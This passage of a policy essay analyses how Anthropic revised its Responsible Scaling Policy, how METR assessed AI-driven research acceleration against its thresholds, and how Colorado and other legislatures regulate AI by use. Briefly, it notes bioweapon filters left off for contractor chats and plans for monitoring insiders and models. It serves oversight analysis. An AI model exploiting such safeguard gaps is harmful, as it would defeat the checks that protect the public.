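Both decisions are good evidence that developers can act on an unsettled concept if they choose beforehand which way to err. But neither company had to give up much, since both had the safeguards ready and released their products on schedule or close to it. Anthropic later described the burden as reasonable. A developer would face a harder choice if the safeguards did not exist yet and it could keep its promise only by holding back a product.

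Anthropic also changed the standard on 14 May 2025, about a week before the release that had to meet it. It removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people ASL-3 security had to protect against. Before that, the policy had excluded only insiders whom a state had compromised in a highly sophisticated way. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that a theft by one of a few employees would add little to it. The argument is plausible, but an outsider can't easily tell a sincere correction from a convenient one made days before the deadline.

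The safeguards also had a gap from May 2025 until April 2026, when the filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learned of this from Anthropic's risk report in August 2026. The policy had allowed Anthropic to rely on access controls and monitoring instead of the full safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users. How a commitment about dangerous capabilities applies can therefore also depend on how the company classifies users.

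### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it reported that this had mostly not happened, because its thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but its staff often could not tell whether the models had crossed them.

Biology was Anthropic's example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results were also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

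This delay creates a problem that better laboratory methods won't solve. If a trial takes nine months and a developer releases a stronger model every four, the result always describes a model that is at least two releases behind. A reassuring result is therefore weak evidence about the newest model. An alarming one would be more useful, because a stronger model is unlikely to be less dangerous. The result of the trial Anthropic supported was neither reassuring nor alarming.

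A precautionary rule works inside Anthropic because staff can apply the safeguards despite this uncertainty. It is less useful for persuading outsiders. The company conceded that its own doubts were a weak basis for asking other developers to accept the same burdens.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed what the thresholds do. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched safeguards to each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Semafor reported that the company dropped the pledge to pause partly because an executive thought unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

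Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. Version 3 also no longer lists detailed controls for future models. Instead, a developer should make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, which replaces something close to a rule with a standard.

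Two new documents partly make up for the lost commitments. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic describes as targets it will grade itself on rather than hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it continues to develop them. The policy requires outside review of any report that covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusions.

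Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past that threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match their safeguards. Neither promise applies if several developers are equally advanced and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it might pause in other circumstances too, but it did not commit to doing so.

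### When AI speeds up AI research

The most closely watched threshold is the one for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic watches it because faster progress could bring all the other dangers before anyone had prepared for them. Anthropic added the first version in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper level was the ability to dramatically accelerate progress.

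By April 2026 the lower level was gone, and a developer could reach the threshold in either of two ways. The first is for the models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, defined in the policy as within a factor of five. The second is for AI progress to accelerate dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research. Anthropic writes in the policy that earlier and more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but it did not include any.

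The acceleration route has two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend could lead to still faster progress.

Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In its example of a baseline year, training compute triples and better methods make each operation three times as effective, which gives a ninefold "effective scaleup". These gains multiply, so two such years would give an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9), and a company that achieves this in one year has doubled its pace.

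Anthropic also distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers. If AI helped each researcher write code twice as fast, progress might speed up much less, since experiments would still wait for chips. An AI company could therefore have enthusiastic staff and impressive productivity figures without being near the threshold.

### A doubling of what?

The result depends on the baseline. Because gains multiply, logarithms turn the comparison into a simple ratio:

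acceleration = ln(this year's scaleup) ÷ ln(baseline yearly scaleup).

For Anthropic's example this gives ln 81 ÷ ln 9 = 2, as it should. An invented company averaged a ninefold scaleup each year from 2023 to 2025, then achieved a hundredfold scaleup in 2026, when it also hired more people and bought more chips. Its analysts estimate that the 2026 scaleup would have been twentyfold without help from AI. Before AI contributed much to research, the company's best sustained pace was twelvefold a year.

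| Baseline | Yearly scaleup | Acceleration in 2026 | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past years | 9 | 2.10 | Yes |
| Best sustained pace without AI's help | 12 | 1.85 | No |
| Estimate for 2026 without AI's help | 20 | 1.54 | No |

The company has crossed the line if it compares 2026 with its past average, but not if it uses either of the other comparisons. Under Anthropic's April 2026 wording, the baseline is the analysts' estimate of twentyfold. No experiment can check this figure, because the company cannot repeat 2026 without AI. If the analysts had estimated tenfold, the acceleration would have been exactly 2 and the company would have met the first condition.

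Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, uses two baselines. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the policy compares the current pace of progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without them. If progress has to be twice as fast as both, the higher baseline sets the threshold. The second baseline has some merit because it ties part of the test to observed progress, but adding it can only make the threshold harder to reach.

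OpenAI's framework avoids some of this difficulty. Its Critical level for self-improvement compares progress with 2024, a baseline that no analyst can revise later. But the comparison attributes everything that has changed since 2024 to AI, including any extra chips and staff. OpenAI's baseline is easier to check, while Anthropic's is closer to the concern people have about AI improving itself.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

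METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about this threshold several times. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low catastrophic risk from automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR regarded as weak evidence.

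Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered models up to 15 July, a week after version 3.4 of the policy took effect. The public version said leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speedup of 2025, but thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

The private version was less definite (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic's central estimate there was only just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

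The public wording, "less than a factor of 2," was accurate but misleading, because readers would take it to mean that a meaningful gap remained. The actual gap was 0.03, far smaller than anyone could measure. METR's later estimate of a similar quantity had a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, more than forty times as wide as the gap.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it treats as an early warning. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then. People with the same private evidence thus mostly agreed on how dangerous the models were, but were unsure whether the models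 had crossed the threshold.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

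The main measurement came from an index that combines many imperfect benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this drop may have occurred because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's recent progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

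METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, so anyone can roughly convert the comparison with the past into the comparison in Anthropic's policy. If the old pace is 1, the current pace is 1.9, and AI accounts for four fifths of the extra 0.9, then the pace without AI's extra help would be 1.18, and the acceleration over that baseline is 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. At the top of METR's confidence interval, the same calculation gives about 2.1.

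By this calculation, Anthropic had probably not doubled its pace through AI alone by October 2026. The calculation assumes that AI contributed little before October 2025. If AI was already helping by then, the pace without it was lower and the acceleration greater. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, drew a different conclusion from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. Mowshowitz reports that she thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

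Readers outside the company can't resolve the disagreement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it didn't want to reveal information that could speed up other developers. This is a real concern with this threshold, because the best evidence that a company has found a way to speed up progress may also show competitors how to do it. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

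The terms of access have varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November study, METR controlled its conclusions and could disclose that redactions had been made.

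### Crossing the line on a forecast

Anthropic announced its answer in documents for investors. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires a prospectus listing the risks to the business. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold.

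The company based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models. The day before, it had written in the document accompanying its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It added that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. The determination is compatible with these statements because it concerned the company's direction rather than a single model.

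There is good reason to allow forecasts, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done and the resulting models exist. A company that waited for conclusive scores would be deciding on safeguards for a stage it had already passed. Like the ASL-3 decision, allowing forecasts shifts the burden of proof towards acting before the evidence is complete.

Forecasts are also harder for others to check. For its November determination, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become or when, so the public has the conclusion without the figures behind it. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but the redactions prevented it from describing them. The August report, by contrast, rested on measurements that an outsider with access could recalculate, as METR did when it arrived at 1.97.

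It is also unclear what the determination obliges Anthropic to do. Under the policy, a company that has reached the threshold plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats, including "concerning behavior by insiders". It also plans to examine its models' behaviour systematically and try to make its own testers better at defeating its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Several of these plans were already goals in Anthropic's February roadmap, so meeting the threshold may change little.

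In the April 2026 version, the stricter duties are to seek outside review and, in the two situations described above, to delay development. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes individually cross the research threshold. But the November determination was about expected models and the overall pace, and the company said that its newest released model had not crossed the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic can meet the threshold without yet having a model that triggers the duty to seek outside review. The promise to delay also covers a model that the company will "imminently develop", but it depends on what competitors are doing.

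Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The public therefore learned the result of the company's public promise from a securities filing, where misleading statements can expose a company to lawsuits.

### Changing one's own terms

The obvious objection to this approach is that a company can rewrite its promises when they become inconvenient. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own record of changes. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before its models reached the current one, and that May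 it narrowed its security standard. In February 2026 it gave up the pledge to pause, and by July it had added a second baseline to the research threshold.

Each change came with a reason, and some of the reasons are good. Assessing models every three months left teams too little time to improve their methods, and tests specified in advance can miss a danger that nobody had thought of. But developers rarely find that their own promises were too weak. A few changes made Anthropic's policy stricter, such as the original threshold for AI research and new thresholds for weapons programmes. Still, most of the changes that mattered as models approached a threshold gave the company more leeway.

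The critics also point to people who relied on the old terms. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. For instance, someone might have taken a job there or opposed a stricter law because the company had promised to stop if necessary. Such people could not undo those decisions when the promise changed.

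Anthropic replies that a promise nobody can keep is worse. The research institute RAND judged that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. If Anthropic had kept such requirements, it might eventually have had to break its word openly or define the standard so loosely that it was easy to meet. The company says it considered looser definitions but rejected them because they would have undermined the policy's purpose.

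This argument is persuasive about the safeguards but less so about the pause. A company can always stop training a model, however hard it would be to secure one against a foreign government. Anthropic could have kept its pledge to pause, though doing so would have been expensive and it came to think the pledge was unwise. Its better argument is that if the most careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that stopped loses influence and the ability to study the strongest models.

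That argument may be right, but it undermines part of the case for developers writing their own thresholds. If one company's restraint is worthless or harmful unless its competitors show restraint too, a threshold that binds only the company that wrote it cannot achieve its main purpose. Anthropic accepts this, writing in its policy that third parties with authority over all the leading developers would probably implement its recommendations best. OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness because it lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

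Version 3 did increase disclosure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he had doubted the value of the new reports but changed his mind because the company revealed a lot of alarming information it could have withheld. One example is the gap in the filters for contractors. METR also needed the report's figures to calculate 1.97. Anthropic replaced a strong promise that outsiders could hardly check with weaker ones that they can check more easily. That may be an improvement for someone trying to understand the risks, but it is not one for someone who wanted a guarantee that the company would stop.

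Companies could reduce the suspicion without giving up the freedom to correct mistakes. A developer could set the wording of its thresholds when it starts training a model and apply later changes only to the next model. Anthropic would then have judged the July 2026 models by the research threshold in force when their training began, and its critics would have had no reason to wonder whether the newer baseline had helped it stay below two. A developer could also publish results under both the old and new wording for one reporting period.

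SB 53 partly holds developers to the thresholds they write. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the state can fine it for not following the version in force. But the law doesn't prevent a developer from weakening its thresholds, and it applies to the framework the developer publishes to comply with it. Anthropic keeps much of that material in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California may have little power to enforce a promise that appears only in the policy.

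## The case for rules that do not need the disputed term

A threshold written by a developer still depends on someone deciding what a model can do. Some legal scholars would instead attach duties to a use, a harm or a company, so that an official could enforce them without deciding whether a program is AI, how capable it is or whether it understands anything. American credit law already works this way. A lender that refuses someone a loan must give specific reasons, whether the refusal came from a loan officer, a logistic regression or a neural network.

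### Horses and computers

The best-known version of the argument is *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996), in which an American judge told a conference of internet lawyers that their subject was like a course on the law of the horse. Courts hear many cases about horses, including bad sales, kicks, racing licences and careless vets. Someone who read them all would still understand little about contracts or negligence, because the principles that decide such cases are not specific to horses. Easterbrook advised developing sound general law on intellectual property and then applying it to computer networks.

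He also argued that lawyers' beliefs about computers were likely to be false and that his own knowledge would be out of date within five years. Where lawmakers had to act, he wanted them to create clear rights that people could trade or give away, since mistakes would then be easy to reverse. He imagined that every file would carry its own copying terms and that software would collect the payments. Most websites came to rely on advertising and subscriptions instead, which lends some support to his doubts about lawyers' predictions.

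Lawrence Lessig replied three years later in *The Law of the Horse* that a general rule can depend on an unstated fact that a technology makes untrue. A state can forbid shops to sell pornography to children, and the ban works because a shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child. Website operators in the 1990s could not tell whether a visitor was a child, so the same ban failed online, and lawmakers had to decide whether to change the law or require changes in the software.

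Both arguments apply to the refused loan. With a regression, a lender can find its reasons by checking which weighted facts lowered the applicant's total. A large neural network has no such simple list. Easterbrook's approach would be to apply the old rule anyway and leave lenders to avoid programs they cannot explain. Lessig's would be to check whether the reasons lenders now send still give applicants any true information.

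### Uses, risks and companies

Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar, applied this thinking to AI in *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023). He listed requirements for legal definitions, such as covering neither too much nor too little, and found that existing definitions of AI failed the most important ones. He proposed that lawmakers name the risk they want to reduce and then its main sources, which could be techniques such as reinforcement learning, applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as moving physical objects. A city worried about wrongful arrests could then regulate police use of facial recognition without defining AI. These narrower terms are also vague at the edges, but people can settle borderline cases by asking whether the danger is present.

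*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) also argues for leaving techniques mostly out of the rules. Programs built for one task, such as scoring tenants or job applicants, raise similar worries about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model can write a children's story, draft a contract or debug a program, and each use carries different dangers. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute, so rules aimed at the model end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

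Their cautionary example is EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which alter genes at random and may be just as risky. The example is not entirely clear-cut, because breeders had already used radiation for decades and EU legislators deliberately exempted older methods with a long safety record. The European Commission gave much the same reason for excluding logistic regression from the AI Act. In both cases, a rule about technique led officials to treat a method's age as evidence of its safety.

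Wang and colleagues accept technical criteria such as compute thresholds as a last resort, under three conditions. It must be impractical to address the risk with rules about uses. The harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself. The benefits of the technical rule must also outweigh its drawbacks. They suggest that AI-assisted biological weapons might qualify, since a law that applies only after the harm occurs would come too late.

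Duties can also apply to companies. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, with a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research. Banking supervisors similarly oversee a whole bank and do not approve each loan. A company's security and its honesty with officials affect all its models, including those it never releases. California's SB 53 partly takes this approach, since only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. An accountant can check that figure. But a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell would be exempt, and California still needs its compute threshold to decide who is a frontier developer.

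In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that experts disagree too deeply about AI's future for officials to calculate its risks. They conclude that governments should prefer measures that help in many possible futures, above all those that make society resilient, meaning able to limit damage and recover from it. One of their examples is fraudulent email. A request for a persuasive message looks the same to a model whether it comes from an advertiser or a thief, but spam filters and browser warnings protect the recipient no matter who or what wrote the message.

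Wang and colleagues recommend something similar for biological weapons. They trace a "risk chain" from a malicious idea through genetic data to a live organism, and look for the points where an attacker depends on other people. A company that sells synthetic DNA, for example, can screen its orders regardless of whether a customer found the sequence through a chatbot or in a journal. But they add that AI might help someone design a weapon from materials nobody controls, or merge several difficult steps into one, so officials who rely on screening would still have to keep track of what models can do.

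### Do language models understand?

The dispute over whether AI models can "understand" language shows little sign of ending, so it is a good test of how far a rule can avoid a disputed term. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 language researchers whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Fifty-one percent agreed and 49 percent disagreed.

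Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways and learns to imitate their messages. It has never seen the things they talk about, so when one of them is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it has nothing useful to send. Later chatbots answer that sort of question easily. Defenders of the argument can reply that these chatbots no longer learn from text alone, because developers also train them on images and on people's judgements of their answers.

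The other side points to evidence from inside models. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. This looks like the internal model that the more demanding sense of understanding requires.

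Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less favourable result in 2024 with a model trained on New York taxi journeys. Its directions were almost always valid, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from them contained roads that do not exist. After they closed 1 percent of the streets, the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. Both experiments used small models built for the purpose, so we cannot infer much from either about a leading chatbot. Neither could persuade anyone who agrees with Searle, because he assumes from the start that the machine behaves perfectly.

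Most rules do not require deciding whether software understands anything. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews software that reads medical scans by looking for evidence that it is safe and effective for its stated purpose. People who disagree about whether the software understands the scan can still read the same error rates. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a new law on automated decisions, uses the word "understand" about people. It requires that anyone who reviews a program's decision have enough information to understand what the output is for, where it is unreliable and which factors produced it.

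### When the test brings the dispute back

A rule about behaviour still needs a test with construct validity, meaning that the test measures what people say it measures. An exam made up entirely of algebra questions might have good construct validity for algebra but poor validity for mathematics as a whole. Wang and colleagues point out that evaluators of general-purpose models often use multiple-choice questions to test broad properties such as "linguistic understanding". In their view, those scores are often only weakly linked to performance on real tasks.

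Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford measured one such gap in a randomised trial first posted in 2025. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever sources they liked. Given the full descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, which was no better than the control group. Many left out details the model needed or did not pick the right suggestion from its answer.

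A health ministry that approved these models because of the 94.9 percent figure would have mistaken a measure of medical knowledge for a measure of help to patients. The models in the trial are old now, and a newer one might ask better questions, but a ministry could learn that only from another trial with real people. Few benchmarks come with evidence of this kind. Another Oxford-led team, which also included Bean, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16 percent of the benchmark papers used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty to compare models, and many benchmarks were meant to measure abilities whose definitions researchers dispute.

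Suppose a hospital wants a program to summarise patients' notes and requires a 98 percent score on a test instead of "understanding". Its staff must then decide which notes to include in the test. If they use only last year's ordinary cases, the program may pass and still fail on a patient unlike any of them. The hospital can deal with much of this objection by adding rare cases and counting dangerous omissions separately. It doesn't have to settle what understanding is, but it still has to listen to people who disagree about it, because their theories predict different failures.

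### Settling the question by declaration

A legislature can also declare an answer by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, denying legal personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024.

These statutes are less strange than they sound, because legal personhood is a status that the law confers rather than a fact about the recipient. Corporations are legal persons and can own property and be sued, though nobody believes that they have feelings. A legislature that refuses the status to AI therefore can't be mistaken about it in the way a scientist could be. The vague definition of "artificial intelligence" also causes little trouble here, since a credit score is not a legal person whether or not it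 counts as AI.

As introduced in September 2025, Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood, marriage and owning property. It would also make the people who own or use a system responsible for harm it causes. Sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain, is a matter of fact, though one that is very hard to establish. Legislators can decide how courts must treat a machine, but they can't settle by vote whether it is sentient. The rule on responsibility would work just as well without the declaration, because a judge can hold an owner liable for damage a machine causes without deciding whether the machine is sentient. If evidence of sentience did emerge, the declaration would prevent courts from considering it until the legislature changed the law.

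### Colorado's two laws

Colorado has tried twice to regulate AI according to how it is used. The first attempt, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), placed duties on anyone who developed or used a "high-risk" AI system. A system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision was one that significantly affected whether a person got education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on what terms. A substantial factor was anything an AI system generated that assisted in the decision and could alter its outcome.

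Lawmakers thus tied the law to decisions but kept the disputed term. They defined an AI system as one that infers from its inputs "how to generate outputs", nearly the same wording as the EU's definition. If the lender with the logistic regression had opened a branch in Denver, its lawyers would have had the same argument over the definition.

Colorado's AI law, SB 24-205, never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 "with reservations" and urged legislators to refine it before it started, according to Health Law Advisor's *Colorado SB 24-205*. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the start date moved from February to 30 June 2026 and that the law drew heavy criticism from industry and a federal legal challenge. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May, weeks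 before the law was due to start, Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed it and replaced it with a narrower one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026).

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | An AI system | Any technology that computes an output from personal data for use in a decision about someone |
| Decisions | Eight areas | Seven areas, without legal services |
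| Link to the decision | The output assists and could alter the outcome | The output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
| Main duties | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, yearly impact assessments, notices, appeals | Documentation, notices, correction of data, human review |
| The lender's regression | Covered only if it is an AI system | Covered if it affects the decision |

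PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the rewrite as a shift from the technology to its results. The 2024 law was already tied to decisions, so the larger change is that the new main definition does not mention AI. The Denver lender no longer has to work out whether its regression infers anything. Legislators dropped the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination but kept the term "consequential decision". The first law's troubles are therefore stronger evidence against its duties and timing than against regulating by use.

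The exceptions still depend on the technology. The Colorado General Assembly excluded spreadsheets that require human analysis, but only if they "do not use machine learning", foundation models or large language models. A loan officer who calculates a score in a spreadsheet, using weights once fitted to past loans, would have to ask whether logistic regression is machine learning. This is the same question as before, though far fewer people will face it.

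### How much did the score matter?

The harder dispute is now over how much the program contributed, rather than what the program is. The 2026 law applies only if a program's output "materially influences" a decision, and the output must actually affect the outcome. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains that this is a higher bar than the old law set, under which it was enough that the output could have altered the result. The new test is also harder to apply, because if an officer saw a bad score and refused the loan, someone has to work out what the officer would have done without the score.

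The attorney general's office first published draft rules with two standards and asked the public to choose between them, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Both versions included a rebuttable presumption of material influence. The October draft settled on one standard and kept a presumption of this kind. Under it, an output is presumed to be a material influence if it concerns the applicant, the person deciding has looked at it, and the decision is consistent with it. The company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

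Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a score and an officer each reject 20 percent of applicants, and the officer glances at the score but ignores it. If their results are unrelated, they will still agree in 68 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Real officers consider the same debts and incomes that the score is based on, so they would agree with it more often.

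Even so, a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence. The lender can do this more easily than a refused applicant, because only the lender has the file and can ask the officer. The burden falls mainly on companies whose staff do think for themselves, since those staff will have to write down how they reached each decision.

Industry and consumer groups want to change the standard in opposite directions. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) wants Colorado to narrow it, noting that California's rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, have urged stronger rules. Crenshaw also asks the state to exempt programs that apply fixed criteria chosen by people, which would bring back the European Commission's distinction between learned and hand-written rules.

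In late November the new law was still due to start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), but xAI's pending lawsuit could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The attorney general also has until 1 January to adopt the rules on notices and consumer rights, so companies may get the final details only as their duties begin. EU companies nearly faced the same problem before legislators postponed the high-risk rules.

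### Models without a fixed use

A rule tied to a use works best when the developer knows what the use will be. The developer of a tenant-scoring program knows that landlords will score tenants with it and can test it for that purpose. But nobody can test a general-purpose model on every job it might be given, and courts are reluctant to hold anyone liable for unforeseeable harms. Wang and colleagues compare the developers of such models to telephone makers, whom nobody holds responsible for crimes planned by phone.

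Colorado's law follows the seller's stated purpose. It exempts tools that answer questions in ordinary language if no "person" markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids such use. Suppose a recruiter pastes fifty CVs into a general chatbot, against its terms, and asks for a ranking. If "person" includes the recruiter, who plainly intends to use the ranking, the exemption fails and the employer has to notify the applicants. If it means only the seller, the ranking falls outside the law because the seller prohibited it. The text allows both readings, though the first fits the law's purpose better.

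Either way, the chatbot's developer owes the employer no documents, because it never offered the product for hiring. The employer would have to explain the program's part in the decision without knowing its limitations or what data it was trained on. State discrimination law still applies to the employer in full, which gives a rejected applicant some protection, but she would have to discover the chatbot's role herself.

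Companies between model developers and customers have a similar problem. In an example from the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a company that builds an application on other firms' language models must collect the model developers' documentation "to the extent possible" and pass it on to its customers. If those developers never marketed their models for consequential decisions, there may be no documentation to collect.

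Dividing the blame afterwards is also hard. In American product liability law, the supplier of a sound component is usually not responsible for a defect in the finished product. Wang and colleagues argue that this rule depends on being able to tell the component from the product. A faulty brake pad can still be identified after someone fits it to a car, but further training changes the model itself, so a court may need expensive expert evidence to find out whose change caused the harm.

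A rule about decisions also cannot cover a model that nobody has used yet. If thieves copy the weights of a dangerous model from a developer's computers, a law like Colorado's does not apply, because no lender, landlord or employer has decided anything. Duties on companies can apply before anyone uses a model, but a legislature has to define which companies have those duties. So far, California and the EU have both done that partly by counting the operations used to train a model.

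## Does acting too early cost more than acting too late?

A legislature that imposes duties before anyone has used a model is partly guessing. People who want to agree on terms first worry that companies could spend years obeying a rule aimed at the wrong thing. Supporters of open terms and compute thresholds worry more about harm done while officials wait for a better definition.

### Collingridge's dilemma

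David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Genus and Stirling quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge argues that people can control a technology while it is young, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

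A regulator can ask ten lenders to change a new scoring program without much trouble, but it will have a harder time once a thousand lenders have built their software and staffing around the program. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust to a technology as it spreads, and that groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct effective control.

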